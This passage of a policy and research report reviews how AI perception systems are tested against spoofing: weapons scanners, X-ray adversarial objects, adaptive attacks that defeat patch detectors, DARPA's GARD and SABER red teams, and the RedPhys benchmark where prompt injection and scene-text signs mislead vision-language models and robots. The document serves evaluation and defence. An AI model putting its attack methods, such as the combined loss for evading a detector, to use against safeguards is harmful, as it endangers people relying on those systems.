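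In the published accounts, testers carried weapons through the scanner but did not alter or disguise them to defeat the classifier, so the test seems to have measured ordinary error. The longer report also ties its finding to the sensitivity level used that day, and neither BBC News nor NBC 5 Chicago gives the false alarm rate at that level. A school using a different setting could see different rates of both missed weapons and false alarms.

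Evolv employees marked passages for deletion in a draft of NCS4's report, including the conclusion that the system did not consistently detect knives. NCS4 told BBC News that it used the draft to collect feedback and did not let Evolv edit the report directly. IPVM's *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results* goes further than the FTC's account, stating that Evolv paid for the test and set its criteria. Payment alone would prove little, since suppliers also pay for laboratory tests under FIDO and ECAC, but those laboratories follow a method that the supplier does not write.

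Evolv defended keeping the details private, arguing that a public "blueprint" for getting round the scanners would make venues less safe. This is a fair reason to withhold the types of knife, as BBC News did, but not the miss rate, which helps a school judge how far to trust the scanner without helping an attacker choose what to carry.

Evolv settled without admitting or denying the FTC's allegations, and a judge approved the order in December 2024, so no court has decided how well Express detects weapons. Evolv says the FTC did not challenge the technology's core efficacy, which is hard to reconcile with the complaint's claims about guns and knives. Evolv is right that the resolution included no monetary relief, as SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry* (2024) reports.

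The order proposed in the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) requires Evolv to have competent and reliable evidence for any claim about detection, false alarms or test results. It does not name a test, set a pass mark or require adversarial testing. It also lets some schools cancel their contracts, but not those that had tried the scanners for at least 30 days before buying. A month's trial would have warned a school about false alarms on laptops, but it would probably have revealed very little about missed knives.

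In Britain, Evolv changed its description of a test based on government standards, then said that an independent company had "tested and validated" its system. The company, Metrix NDT, replied that it had carried out tests but had not validated anything, according to Silicon UK's *AI Security Company Backtracks On UK Testing Claims*. Buyers who see a system described as "validated" should ask who set the criteria for passing.

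### Physical attacks on X-ray detectors

The Evolv test shows how a scanner can miss ordinary weapons. In *X-Adv*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) studied deliberate attacks on baggage screening, using physical objects designed to make a detector err when packed in the same bag as a prohibited item. They presented the work at the USENIX Security conference and describe it as the first study of this kind of physical attack on X-ray detection.

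The team first tested four research detectors, with full access to each, on stored X-ray images of bags containing knives and scissors. It measured accuracy as mean average precision, which combines how many items a detector finds with how many of its detections are correct, over a range of thresholds. The detectors scored between 65% and 74% without an attack and between 19% and 23% with one. Adding similar objects that the team had not optimised reduced the scores by only 6 to 12 percentage points, so clutter explains a small part of the drop.

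For the physical test, the team made real objects and collected 80 images with a commercial scanner. The team designed the objects using one detector and tested them on others trained on different data, so the attack had to transfer between detectors.

| Accuracy (mAP) in the physical test | DOAM | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 91% | 95% |
| Attack, conditions best for the attacker | 33% | 25% |
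| Attack, conditions slightly changed | 51% | 57% |
| Attack, conditions left to chance | 76% | 76% |

The attack transferred much better than the altered stop signs did to most commercial cars, but its targets were research models. Liu and colleagues could not use the scanner's own detection software, which is a trade secret. They also worked with flat images, while the scanners on ECAC's prohibited-items list use computed tomography, which builds a three-dimensional picture from many views. The results are a good reason to test those products against such objects, but they don't show how the products would perform.

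The accuracy measure is another problem. In the main attack, any wrong label counted as a success, even though a bag whose knife the detector calls scissors would still be searched if both are prohibited. Liu and colleagues also tried a version meant to remove the item from the output. This attack looked weaker by mAP, which fell to 39%, compared with 23% under the main attack. But at a confidence threshold of 0.8 it caused 1,632 missed detections, compared with 1,274 for the main attack, which had lowered mAP partly by producing false detections. Those false detections might lead an officer to open the bag. Alarm-only screening should be judged by the share of bags with a prohibited item that pass without any alarm at the airport's own threshold, and mAP ranked the two attacks in the wrong order for that purpose.

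## Shared test platforms for military and robot vision

Most of the tests on traffic signs, lidars and baggage scanners were one-off studies. Each team chose its own models, attacks and definition of success, so success rates from different studies may not be comparable. A shared test platform standardises those choices and lets other teams run the same test on a new model or defence. However, a platform can include only existing attacks, and a defence that stops all of them may still be easy to defeat with a new one.

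### Why old attacks flatter new defences

An attacker with full access to a model usually designs the attack through a step-by-step search. Software works out which small change to the pattern would most reduce the model's score for the correct label, makes that change and repeats. The direction of the best small change is called the gradient.

If a developer adds a step that rounds every pixel to one of eight brightness levels, a tiny change to the pattern usually disappears in the rounding, so the gradient is zero and the search never leaves its starting point. The measured success rate falls, perhaps to almost nothing, but patterns that fool the model still exist, and an attacker who knows about the rounding can look for them in another way.

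Defences that withstand standard attacks often fail against adaptive attacks, which are designed to defeat them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on misleading or useless gradients. Its new attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh partly. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) then showed that thirteen newer defences could also be defeated. This result was more worrying because the developers of those defences had known about the problem and tried to test with adaptive attacks. In hardware, lidar fingerprinting likewise withstood ordinary flooding but failed against an attack designed for it.

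### The steps of an adaptive evaluation

Suppose a car maker puts a patch detector in front of its sign classifier, and the car ignores any image whose detector score reaches a threshold. To find out how much the detector helps, a tester starts by reading the design and the code to learn how each stage processes an image and what makes the car ignore it.

The tester then looks for the component that the defence depends on, for example by switching off components one at a time. If an old attack works again when the patch detector is off, the patch detector is providing the protection, and the new attack has to defeat it.

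Next the tester needs a loss, a number that the search tries to make as small as possible. For an altered image *x*, let

*c*(*x*) = (score of the correct label) − (highest score of any other label)

*d*(*x*) = (patch detector's score) − (patch detector's threshold)

The attack succeeds only if both numbers are below zero. Adding them together seems natural but can mislead the search. Suppose pattern A has *c* = −5 and *d* = 1, while pattern B has *c* = −0.5 and *d* = −0.5. The sum is −4 for A and −1 for B, so the search prefers A, which the detector catches. A better loss is the larger of the two numbers:

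*L*(*x*) = max(*c*(*x*), *d*(*x*))

This gives 1 for A and −0.5 for B, so the search now ranks the pattern that works higher. Tramèr and colleagues recommend checking that a better loss always means a better attack. If the defence includes a step such as rounding, the tester can calculate the gradient using a smooth approximation of that step, but must still judge the result on the real defence. If the defence is random, the tester can average over many random draws, as in expectation over transformation.

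Finally, the tester checks that stronger attacks never do worse than weaker ones. An attacker who may cover 20% of a sign can choose to cover 10%, so the true success rate of the best attack cannot fall as the permitted area grows. If the measured rate falls, say from 45% to 30%, the cause is chance or a poor search. Likewise, an attacker with full access can still use a black-box attack. If a black-box attack does better than the white-box one, the white-box search has failed, and its low success rate is weak evidence that the defence works. An attack allowed unlimited changes should succeed every time, since the attacker could replace the picture.

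These checks can expose a bad test, but passing them does not prove that the tester found the best attack. Tramèr and colleagues also concluded that no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences and that nobody can fully automate adaptive attacks. Any shared platform therefore still needs a person to study each new defence.

### GARD, Armory and APRICOT

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, addressed spoofing in a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD). DARPA paid some teams to build defences and others to test them. Two Six Technologies developed Armory, the programme's main test software. A tester lists the dataset, model, attack, defence and metrics in a configuration file, and Armory runs the test with fixed software versions so that another team can repeat it.

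Armory's scenarios include classifying satellite photographs, recognising speech, identifying actions in video and detecting objects in simulated streets. Its metrics include accuracy with and without an attack. For object detection, it can also report how often the detector misses real objects, how often it mislabels them and how many false objects it adds per image. These figures distinguish hiding attacks from appearing attacks, whereas a single accuracy score would combine them, as the X-ray tests showed.

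In the simulated streets, the software places the attack pattern on a marked surface and adjusts its perspective, so a tester can generate a new pattern for each defence. Testers can't do this with *APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2020), another product of the programme, because its patterns are already printed. *APRICOT* contains more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches in public places, taken at different distances and angles and in different light. The patches are appearing attacks, each designed to make one of three common object detectors report a particular object.

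Braunegg and colleagues found that a patch could still trigger a detection of the intended object in an uncontrolled setting, sometimes even on a detector it was not designed for, but that doing so reliably was hard. They also found that software could flag the patches effectively. Nobody had designed the patches to avoid being flagged, however, so this result shows that the software can find existing patches but is much weaker evidence of how well it would work against an attacker who knows about it.

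APRICOT is most useful as a quick check. If a detector reports nonexistent objects in these photographs, its developer should fix that weakness. Reporting none is weaker evidence, because the detector may just differ too much from the three detectors originally targeted. GARD's most lasting result is probably its tools, but it remained unclear how well the findings apply in the field. DARPA's official page for SABER, a later programme, still describes the operational security risks of battlefield AI as largely unknown.

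### SABER's plan for a battlefield red team

DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) is the call for proposals for a programme that aims to build a red team that can attack complete military systems under realistic conditions. It sets out two nine-month exercises, one with a self-driving ground vehicle and one with a small helicopter-like drone. Each exercise has four week-long experiments. In the first, the red team uses only existing tools, which gives a baseline for judging the tools that contractors develop later.

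The red team gets no passwords, model weights or hidden access in advance. It can combine physical attacks, cyberattacks and radio or light interference, but these must work through the AI. For example, the team may tamper with camera data so that the vehicle steers wrongly, but it may not take over the steering directly. Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, marks eight points where an attacker could interfere, from the scene in front of the sensors to the database of training images. Testing only patches would cover a small part of this range.

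DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds that the experiments will vary how much the red team knows about the target system, from full access to almost no knowledge. This should help distinguish robust systems from ones that are merely unfamiliar to the attackers, which the four-car traffic-sign study could not do.

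The red team's score, called AI red team effectiveness (ARTE), is:

ARTE = 1 ÷ (θ_P × *P* + θ_T × *T* + θ_C × *C*)

*P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without one. Performance means average speed towards a goal for the ground vehicle and the share of missions completed for the drone. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of the attack, scaled between 0 and 1. The θ values are weights that add up to 1. DARPA wants the score to rise by 40% over the baseline by the end of each exercise.

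The formula gives the red team credit for quick and cheap attacks, which is sensible, since an attack that takes a month to prepare may be useless in battle. But the score alone can obscure how much an attack affected the vehicle. Suppose *P* has a weight of 0.5 and the other two have 0.25 each. If an attack cuts the vehicle's speed by 20% (*P* = 0.8) and *T* and *C* are both 0.6, ARTE is 1 ÷ 0.7, or 1.43. If the team then reduces *T* and *C* to 0.2, ARTE rises to 2.0, and the team has met its 40% target without slowing the vehicle more. Readers of a future report would need all three components as well as the score.

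Scoring by average speed also favours some attacks over others. A false obstacle slows the vehicle, which directly improves the red team's score. Hiding a real ditch might let the vehicle drive faster until it crashes, so the score then depends on how the testers treat an unfinished run.

### What is public about SABER so far

By October 2026, at least three contracts were public. BAE Systems received one on 1 February 2026, according to SAM Daily's copy of the official notice, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026). Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) gives its value as $3.9 million. BidPulsar, which republishes government notices, lists a $4.7 million award to Lockheed Martin with the same date. In May, Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million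 contract that includes field tests.

DARPA planned four months of preparation before the first exercise. If preparation began with the February awards, the first exercise would run from June 2026 to February 2027, and the second from March to November 2027. Neither DARPA nor the contractors seem to have published results yet.

The results may never become fully public. Participants in the exercises need a SECRET clearance, and DARPA must approve any publication. Some secrecy is justified, as it is with airport screening. But publishing overall figures, such as the average loss of speed at each level of access, would reveal little and would help civilian testers judge their own laboratory results.

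DARPA has also excluded work on defences from SABER, although Kitware's announcement mentions protection against attacks. The red team will still share what it learns with the system's developers. DARPA has ruled out language models and other generative AI as well, so SABER will not cover robots that read a scene and reason about it in words.

### RedPhys and models that reason about a scene

Lou, Zheng and Zhao (2026), in *REDPHYS*, present a test platform for vision-language models, which take a picture and a written question and answer in words. A robot developer might use such a model to decide whether a gripper has picked up a cup, and a car developer might use one to predict what the vehicle ahead will do.

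RedPhys has 832 cases in seven domains: driving, object manipulation, grasping, physics, first-person assistance, diagnostics and general questions about a scene. The tasks involve perceiving, predicting, reasoning, evaluating and planning. Lou and colleagues ran 12 attack methods on 13 models, including Google's Gemini-3-Flash, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-Mini and two NVIDIA models with extra training in physical reasoning. They prepared every attack in advance, without access to the tested model, and tried each one once.

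They count any wrong answer as a successful attack. But the models also gave wrong answers to 32.9% of the questions when nobody attacked them, so the published success rates have to be read against that figure:

| Method | What the attacker changes | Wrong answers, average of 13 models |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | nothing | 32.9% |
| PhysPatch | faint changes in selected parts of the image | 33.0% |
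| ImageMix | visibly blends in a second picture | 44.8% |
| FOA-Attack | faint changes across the image | 48.1% |
| FigStep | adds a separate image of misleading text | 49.4% |
| AnyAttack | faint changes, made in a single step | 49.9% |
| Chain-of-Attack | faint changes, guided by image captions | 54.6% |
| PromptInject | adds an instruction to the written question | 64.8% |

PhysPatch had almost no effect, despite a nominal success rate of 33%. PromptInject clearly worked, raising the share of wrong answers by 31.9 percentage points, so it must have made wrong at least 48% of the answers that would otherwise have been right. RedPhys could separate an attack's effect from the model's ordinary errors by counting only the cases that the model gets right without an attack, as Eykholt and colleagues did with their stop signs.

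PhysPatch is also the only one of these attacks that represents something a person could print and stick on an object. It failed, but Lou and colleagues let the patch change each pixel by at most 16 out of 255 brightness levels, or about 6% of the range. A real sticker can be any colour, so the failure is weak evidence that bold printed patches are harmless to these models.

Larger models made fewer mistakes overall but were not reliably harder to attack. Under PromptInject, a model with 9 billion parameters answered wrongly 63.7% of the time, and one from the same family with 122 billion did so 64.3% of the time. In a smaller test of 400 cases, letting a model reason at length before answering raised PromptInject's success rate from 54.6% to 66.8% but barely changed the rates for attacks on the image. NVIDIA's extra training in physical reasoning did not help, and one of the company's models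 had the highest average error rate under attack.

Lou and colleagues also tested three defences. The best, BlueSuffix, uses another language model to rewrite the question and remove injected instructions. It cut the success rate of PromptInject from 65.6% to 43.9% on nine models. The attack was prepared before the defence was in place, so an attacker who knew about the rewriting might phrase the instruction to survive it. PAD, a defence meant to remove patches, hardly changed any result, but the published comparison does not include PhysPatch, the attack PAD should work best against.

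### Words in the scene

Both text attacks in RedPhys need access to the model's input, because PromptInject changes the question and FigStep supplies an extra image. Against a robot, they would amount to injection attacks. A passer-by usually can't do either, but can hold up a sign where the robot's camera will see it.

Text in the scene works as an attack because a vision-language model learns to read words as well as recognise objects, and often has no reliable way to tell which text to follow as instructions. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) attached a note with the word "iPod" to an apple, and the model labelled the apple an iPod. If a model chooses actions, text in the scene can also act as a command.

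The Drive covered a 2026 experiment in which a small vehicle followed a sign down a hallway. Its written output mentioned possible obstacles, so a tester who scored only that output could have recorded a sensible warning and missed the more important result, that the vehicle moved.

Making the model ignore all text in the scene should stop the attack, but it would also stop a car from obeying a "Road closed" sign that it has never seen before. A fair test needs at least three kinds of sign: the attacker's, a genuine one that the robot should follow, and one with irrelevant words, to check whether any unexpected sign would change the robot's behaviour. The defences in RedPhys offer little help with text inside images. BlueSuffix increased FigStep's success rate from 49.1% to 50.8%, presumably because rewriting the question doesn't change the words in the picture.

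### Judging the attack by the action

Different wrong answers can lead to very different actions. If a driving model says that the car ahead will turn left instead of right, the result may be a collision or no change. Lou and colleagues asked people whether it would be unsafe for a machine to act on the wrong answers that the attacks aimed for. They judged 73.8% of these answers unsafe in driving and 36.7% in manipulation. They also judged 5.7% of the correct answers unsafe, so even a perfect score on the questions would not guarantee safe behaviour.

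The choice of success measure can also change which attack looks strongest. On 400 cases with one model, Lou and colleagues measured how much more often each attack produced the particular wrong answer that the attacker wanted:

| Method | Wrong answers | Rise compared with no attack | Rise in the attacker's chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-Attack | 55.2% | 23.8 points | 15.9 points |
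| PromptInject | 55.0% | 23.6 points | 29.4 points |
| FOA-Attack | 49.5% | 18.1 points | 19.1 points |
| FigStep | 47.8% | 16.4 points | 21.6 points |
| PhysPatch | 30.1% | −1.3 points | 0.2 points |

Chain-of-Attack and PromptInject caused almost the same number of errors, but PromptInject produced the attacker's chosen error nearly twice as often. Any error may be enough for an attacker who wants a warehouse robot to stop working, but one who wants it to put a parcel on the wrong lorry needs a specific error. Chain-of-Attack is the weakest of the four successful attacks at producing specific errors.

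Even when an attack aims for a specific answer, its success rate needs to be compared with how often models give that answer without an attack. In a separate check without an attack, eight models picked the attacker's answer 25.5% of the time. They answered about two thirds of the questions correctly, so roughly three quarters of their mistakes were the attacker's answer. The models were therefore not choosing at random, although Lou and colleagues point out that 25.5% is close to the rate for random choice among four options.

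For a robot, the error rate in ordinary use should also count wrong actions. Suppose a delivery robot stops for an attacker's sign in 30% of trials. The sign has little effect if the robot also stops for no reason in 28% of ordinary trips, but it is a serious threat if that rate is 1%. The ordinary-use rate also reveals when a defence works only by making the robot refuse to move. SABER includes this comparison in its score by dividing performance under attack by performance without an attack.

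### What simulations and photographs miss

DARPA argues that laboratory results may not hold in the field, because researchers often assume direct access to the model and its input and test single images under tightly controlled conditions. It therefore treats published success rates as an upper bound on what attacks achieve in practice.

That is reasonable for a particular patch, but doubtful for attacks in general. A laboratory that replays old attacks can underestimate a determined attacker. A complete system can also make an error worse, for instance when a car keeps a false sign in memory after detecting it in a single frame.

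Mild changes to an attacked image can also raise or lower the error rate. Lou and colleagues rotated, resized and brightened or darkened their attacked images to imitate some effects of a real camera. The share of wrong answers fell from 49.5% to 42.2% under FOA-Attack but rose from 55.2% to 58.2% under Chain-of-Attack. Neither test involved printing the images or photographing the prints, and RedPhys uses single images, so the results don't show how the attacks would perform as a robot approaches.

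Evidence from real-world tests is still fairly scarce. Li and colleagues list 14 physical attacks in their summary of attacks on robot vision, but they list real-world data as the test material for only four. The true number is somewhat higher, because they list only two image datasets for the stop-sign stickers, which Eykholt and colleagues also tested by filming real signs from a car. Several of the other attacks were tested in driving simulators.

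In a simulator, a tester can repeat the same approach to a sign while changing only the angle of the sun, and can let the vehicle crash without hurting anyone. Simulators also allow more runs, which gives a tighter bound on an attack's success rate. If an attack never succeeds in 1,000 independent simulated runs, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is about 0.3%. A week on a test range might allow 20 runs under one set of conditions, and no successes in 20 gives a bound of about 14%. However, the simulated bound applies only to the simulated vehicle.

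The two methods therefore work best together. Testers can use the simulator to search for attacks and find the most dangerous conditions, then run the strongest attacks on the real vehicle, along with unattacked runs on the same course. The real-vehicle tests should include some conditions in which the simulated attack failed. If the attack succeeds there, the simulator is inaccurate for those conditions, and testers should recheck other cases in which it showed an attack failing.

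## What approval rules for vehicles and high-risk AI require

Car makers largely decide which attacks to simulate and which to try on a track. In Europe, Japan and many other markets, a public authority must approve a car's design before the maker can sell it, a process called type approval. Much of what the authority checks comes from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose rules on attacks and automated driving rely mainly on documents, audits and tests that the maker designs. A maker does not have to show that its car reads a fixed percentage of altered stop signs.

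### Regulation 155 and its threat list

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) sets out a two-stage approval process for cyber security. An approval authority first examines the maker's procedures for finding, treating and monitoring risks, and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. It then examines each vehicle type. The maker must carry out an exhaustive risk assessment, protect the vehicle against the risks identified, and test whether the protection works. The authority checks the documents and tests a vehicle to verify that the maker has implemented the measures described. These tests cover only a sample of the measures, mainly those against risks the maker rated as high.

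The authority's tests therefore depend heavily on the maker's assessment. If the maker never considered altered stop signs, it will have documented no measure against them for the authority to test.

An annex restricts this freedom by listing threats that every maker must consider. Two entries concern manipulated sensor input. One is interference with "short range wireless systems or sensors", which could plausibly include a laser aimed at a lidar. The other is tampering with the information a sensor collects, such as by holding a magnet near a gearbox sensor. The list does not mention altered signs or other objects designed to fool a classifier. UNECE's vehicle forum improved the explanations and examples for spoofing in 2023, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2023), a website that tracks vehicle rules, but the spoofing entries in the current text still concern false messages, such as fake satellite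 navigation signals.

The listed countermeasures don't suit sensors very well either. For false messages, the vehicle must verify that what it receives is authentic, but a stop sign carries no signature that a car could check. For interference with sensors, the annex prescribes security controls on systems with remote access, which would not stop a beam of light. The annex also suggests comparing data from different sources, a form of sensor fusion, but only for falsified vehicle data such as mileage.

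The UNECE rules also require manufacturers to consider any other relevant risk, and to find a suitable countermeasure where the listed one is irrelevant or insufficient. An authority could use these clauses to address the gaps by insisting on tests with altered signs. It is hard to find out whether any has, because authorities exchange their methods and minimum performance levels through a secure database.

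### The new rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026 the same forum adopted two texts on automated driving systems, which perform the whole driving task under defined conditions. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that use type approval and recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 is a template for a wider group that includes the United States and China. According to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of the template, and may decline if it gives reasons.

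Regulation 185 cannot take effect before the end of January 2027, so in October 2026 no car has approval under it. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave member countries six months to object, and the regulation takes effect only if no more than a fifth of them do. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the rules would probably enter into force within about a month, which was too early for Regulation 185.

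Both texts require a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough for the market. The maker must show that the system drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human. It must support the argument with simulations, track tests and road tests, then monitor the cars in use and report serious events. According to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the rules rely more on these elements than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria".

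The human benchmark may be more useful against altered signs than the cyber security list. A careful driver stops at a stop sign with a few stickers on it and ignores a poster that only a detector would take for a sign. A car that drives through the stop sign or brakes for the poster falls short of that benchmark, whether or not anyone intended to fool it.

However, someone has to include these cases in the safety case. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's blog post, authorities are expected to check that the maker's scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions. Graffiti on a sign is clearly foreseeable. A maker could argue that a pattern optimised against its own classifier is not, though each published attack weakens that argument. Makers also have some freedom in applying the benchmark. According to GlobalAutoRegs'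 *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a proposed amendment to the draft guidance would let them explain how they determine what a competent driver would do, with no presumption that one method is better than another.

Monitoring cars in use may not reveal a hiding attack either. A car that never detected the stop sign has no record of missing it, so the maker may have nothing to report unless there is a crash or a complaint.

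The new rules also leave out driver assistance, the category that includes most cars with sign recognition today. Under the separate UN rules for such systems, reproduced on EUR-Lex, drivers are always responsible and must constantly monitor the road. If stickers prevent one of these cars from recognising a stop sign, the last safeguard is the driver noticing it.

### One stop sign, several standards

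Makers usually build their evidence on international standards. UNECE mentions three of them in a footnote, as examples of what an assessor should know, so following them is not an explicit condition of approval. ISO/SAE 21434 covers deliberate attacks on a vehicle's electronics. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise although nothing is broken, for instance because a camera can't cope with low sun, and it excludes cyber security threats. ISO 26262 covers faults. A newer document, ISO/PAS 8800 from 2024, deals with AI in road vehicles, including unsafe behaviour caused by a model's inadequate outputs. Each of the following events could make a car miss the same stop sign:

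| Event | Main document |
|---|---|
| The camera's electronics fail and the picture freezes | ISO 26262 |
| A branch covers half the sign, and a working camera misses it | ISO 21448 |
| The model misses a faded sign because its training images contained too few | ISO/PAS 8800, with ISO 21448 |
| An attacker gets into the wiring and replaces the video | ISO/SAE 21434 and Regulation 155 |
| An attacker puts stickers on the sign that fool the classifier | no single document |

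Safety and security engineers may each consider the stickers the other department's responsibility, and both can defend that position. The safety engineers may point out that their standard excludes deliberate attacks. The security engineers may reply that nobody has touched the car's electronics or data, and that the problem is a classifier that reads signs badly. ISO/PAS 8800 gives the company a good reason to examine the model's weakness, but a team could do that by testing only random dirt and scratches, without searching for the most harmful pattern.

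Even if the security engineers accept the problem, they may rate the risk too low. ISO/SAE 21434 combines the harm an attack could do with how feasible it is. One method it offers judges feasibility by the effort and resources the attack requires, much as laboratories score injected video. A sign pattern that takes experts months to design would get a low feasibility rating, which the company would have to raise as soon as somebody published the pattern. The standard also allows a company to accept a risk if it records why.

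The simplest remedy is probably to give one team responsibility for altered signs, whatever the attacker's intention. Security staff can supply the patterns, and safety staff can add them to the scenarios they already run, so the same results support both approvals.

### Ordinary objects in the US braking tests

The United States lets carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards rather than requiring type approval, and NHTSA investigates after sale. The standard for automatic emergency braking, FMVSS No. 127, issued in 2024, contains fixed tests with numerical limits, including two for false activation. In one, the car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate of the kind used to cover roadwork trenches, which reflects radar strongly. In the other, it drives between two parked cars at the same speed. In both tests, the system must not add 0.25 g or more (about 2.5 metres per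 second squared) to the driver's own braking.

These tests measure false alarms in ordinary traffic. The plate and the parked cars are realistic triggers, but nobody chose their shape or position to fool a particular classifier, and manufacturers know them in advance. NHTSA described the tests as a minimum when it proposed them in 2023, and expected manufacturers to do more. A car that passes may still brake hard for a false lidar echo or a picture of a pedestrian.

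An adversarial version of the test could keep the same speed and braking limit but let testers search for an object that triggers the brakes. The search would need a time limit and a check that a human driver would not also brake for the object. Testers would have to report how many objects they tried, because a maker learns something different from one success in 500 designs than from a success on the first attempt.

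Such a test would be hard to fit into American law, which requires safety standards to be stated in objective terms. A maker must be able to determine whether its car complies before selling it, which it can't do if the result depends on how inventive NHTSA's testers are. NHTSA could publish a fixed set of attack objects instead, but makers would tune their cars to that set, just as they can with the plate.

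### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is unusual among these laws because it addresses the problem directly. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Their safeguards must include, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". The article does not distinguish between altered pixels and altered objects, so a mask or a sticker seems to count. It does not set an error rate or prescribe a test. A separate article requires suppliers to state in their instructions the level of robustness and cybersecurity they tested, which should at least give buyers a figure or description to question.

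Few of the classifiers tested for spoofing fall directly under Article 15 of the EU AI Act. The act leaves cars and airport security equipment to their own sector laws, although the European Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. The high-risk list excludes face checks that only confirm a person's claimed identity, such as those that unlock a phone, and it does not clearly cover a weapons scanner at a stadium. It does cover a system that picks banned gamblers out of a crowd, because the system identifies people at a distance. It might also cover a camera system that helps to control road traffic, if the system serves as a safety component.

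The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, also gave suppliers more time to comply. It moved the deadline from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems on the market before their deadline generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly, so a casino's system from early 2027 could remain outside the rules for years.

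Late technical standards were a main reason for the delay. CEN and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC, are responsible for turning Article 15 into detailed requirements, and they were still drafting the standard on AI cyber security when the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025. Once the EU recognises such a standard, a supplier that follows it is presumed to meet the part of the law that the standard covers. A supplier of remote face identification may also assess its own system if it applies recognised standards in full. Otherwise, an outside body must assess it. If the cyber security standard requires only a documented risk assessment, recognising it could reduce independent testing.

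### A documented argument or a pass mark

The best argument for documented processes is that attacks change faster than regulations. The drafters of the UN cyber security rules did not try to list every risk or specify technical solutions, as their co-chair explained in a 2019 session report on GlobalAutoRegs. Regulation 155 instead requires vehicle makers to report at least once a year on new attacks and confirm that their countermeasures still work. A single test before the first sale cannot confirm this. A test using a fixed set of altered signs from 2018 would have relied on patterns that mostly failed on commercial systems, and would have missed the generated posters that later fooled two of those systems.

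Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, supports safety cases but argues that comparing a car with an imaginary careful driver is not enough without objective criteria. It warned NHTSA that without independent evaluation, a safety case could become "a documentation exercise" in which the maker alone decides that its car is safe enough. This risk is greater in the United States than under type approval, where an authority reviews the file before sale. But even a reviewer may not easily be able to tell from an argument about altered signs whether the maker's testers searched hard or stopped after a few weak patterns.

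Numerical limits also let outsiders compare products. FIDO's limit of 7% for each type of fake face may be debatable, but a buyer knows what it means and another laboratory can repeat the test. Without a limit, two makers could each persuade an authority that their cars handle altered signs acceptably, even if one car missed 1% of them and the other 20%. The public also favors more concrete tests. In a 2024 Consumer Reports survey of 2,130 American adults, 59% strongly supported a "vision test" for driverless cars and another 20% somewhat supported it, though the question concerned ordinary road users and objects, not attacks.

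A rule could combine the two. The safety case would state a miss rate for altered signs and the number of drives it was based on, and the authority would check that rate using patterns it had not shown the maker. A high miss rate on those patterns would show the maker's argument was wrong. The UN drafting group could still add such a check, since GlobalAutoRegs lists at least two more rounds of amendments to the automated driving rules, with final drafts due by January 2029.

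## How testing changes when no person is being recognised

A regulator that wanted to limit how often cars misread altered signs could not simply copy FIDO's 7% limit. That limit applies to a test in which someone stands in front of a camera, tries to pass as another person and has only a few attempts. Few of these conditions hold in tests where no person is being recognised.

| | Face verification | Injected video | Traffic signs | Lidar | Weapon screening |
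|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker wants | to pass as one particular person | the same, from a distance | to hide a sign or make one appear | to hide an obstacle or make one appear | to get an item through unnoticed |
| One trial | one transaction | one injected session | one drive past the sign | one approach | one bag or walk-through |
| Bona fide input | an honest user | an honest user | an ordinary road scene | an ordinary road scene | a harmless bag or visitor |
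| Must the attacker be present? | yes | no | only to put the object up | equipment must stay nearby | somebody must carry the item |
| Repeat attempts | often about five | thousands, by program | every passing car | every passing car, while the aim holds | few, since an alarm leads to a search |
| Error metric | IAPAR for each species | difficulty score of each attack that works | success rate per drive | points removed, pedestrians missed, crashes | detection probability, false alarm rate |
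| Pass mark | 7% or 15% per species (FIDO) | no repeatable attack within the tested level | none | none | confidential at airports, usually none at venues |
| Who tests | accredited laboratories | laboratories, or the supplier at the lowest level | researchers and car makers | mostly researchers | aviation laboratories; at venues, often the supplier |

An altered road sign keeps working after the attacker has left. FIDO can tolerate a 7% attack success rate partly because a phone stops accepting faces after a few failures, but a car maker can't limit how many of its cars drive past a sign. If 2,000 cars with the same software pass an altered sign each day and it fools the software 1% of the time, 20 cars react to it daily. The maximum success rate allowed for cars should therefore depend on how many cars are likely to encounter the same object, and would probably have to be far below 7%.

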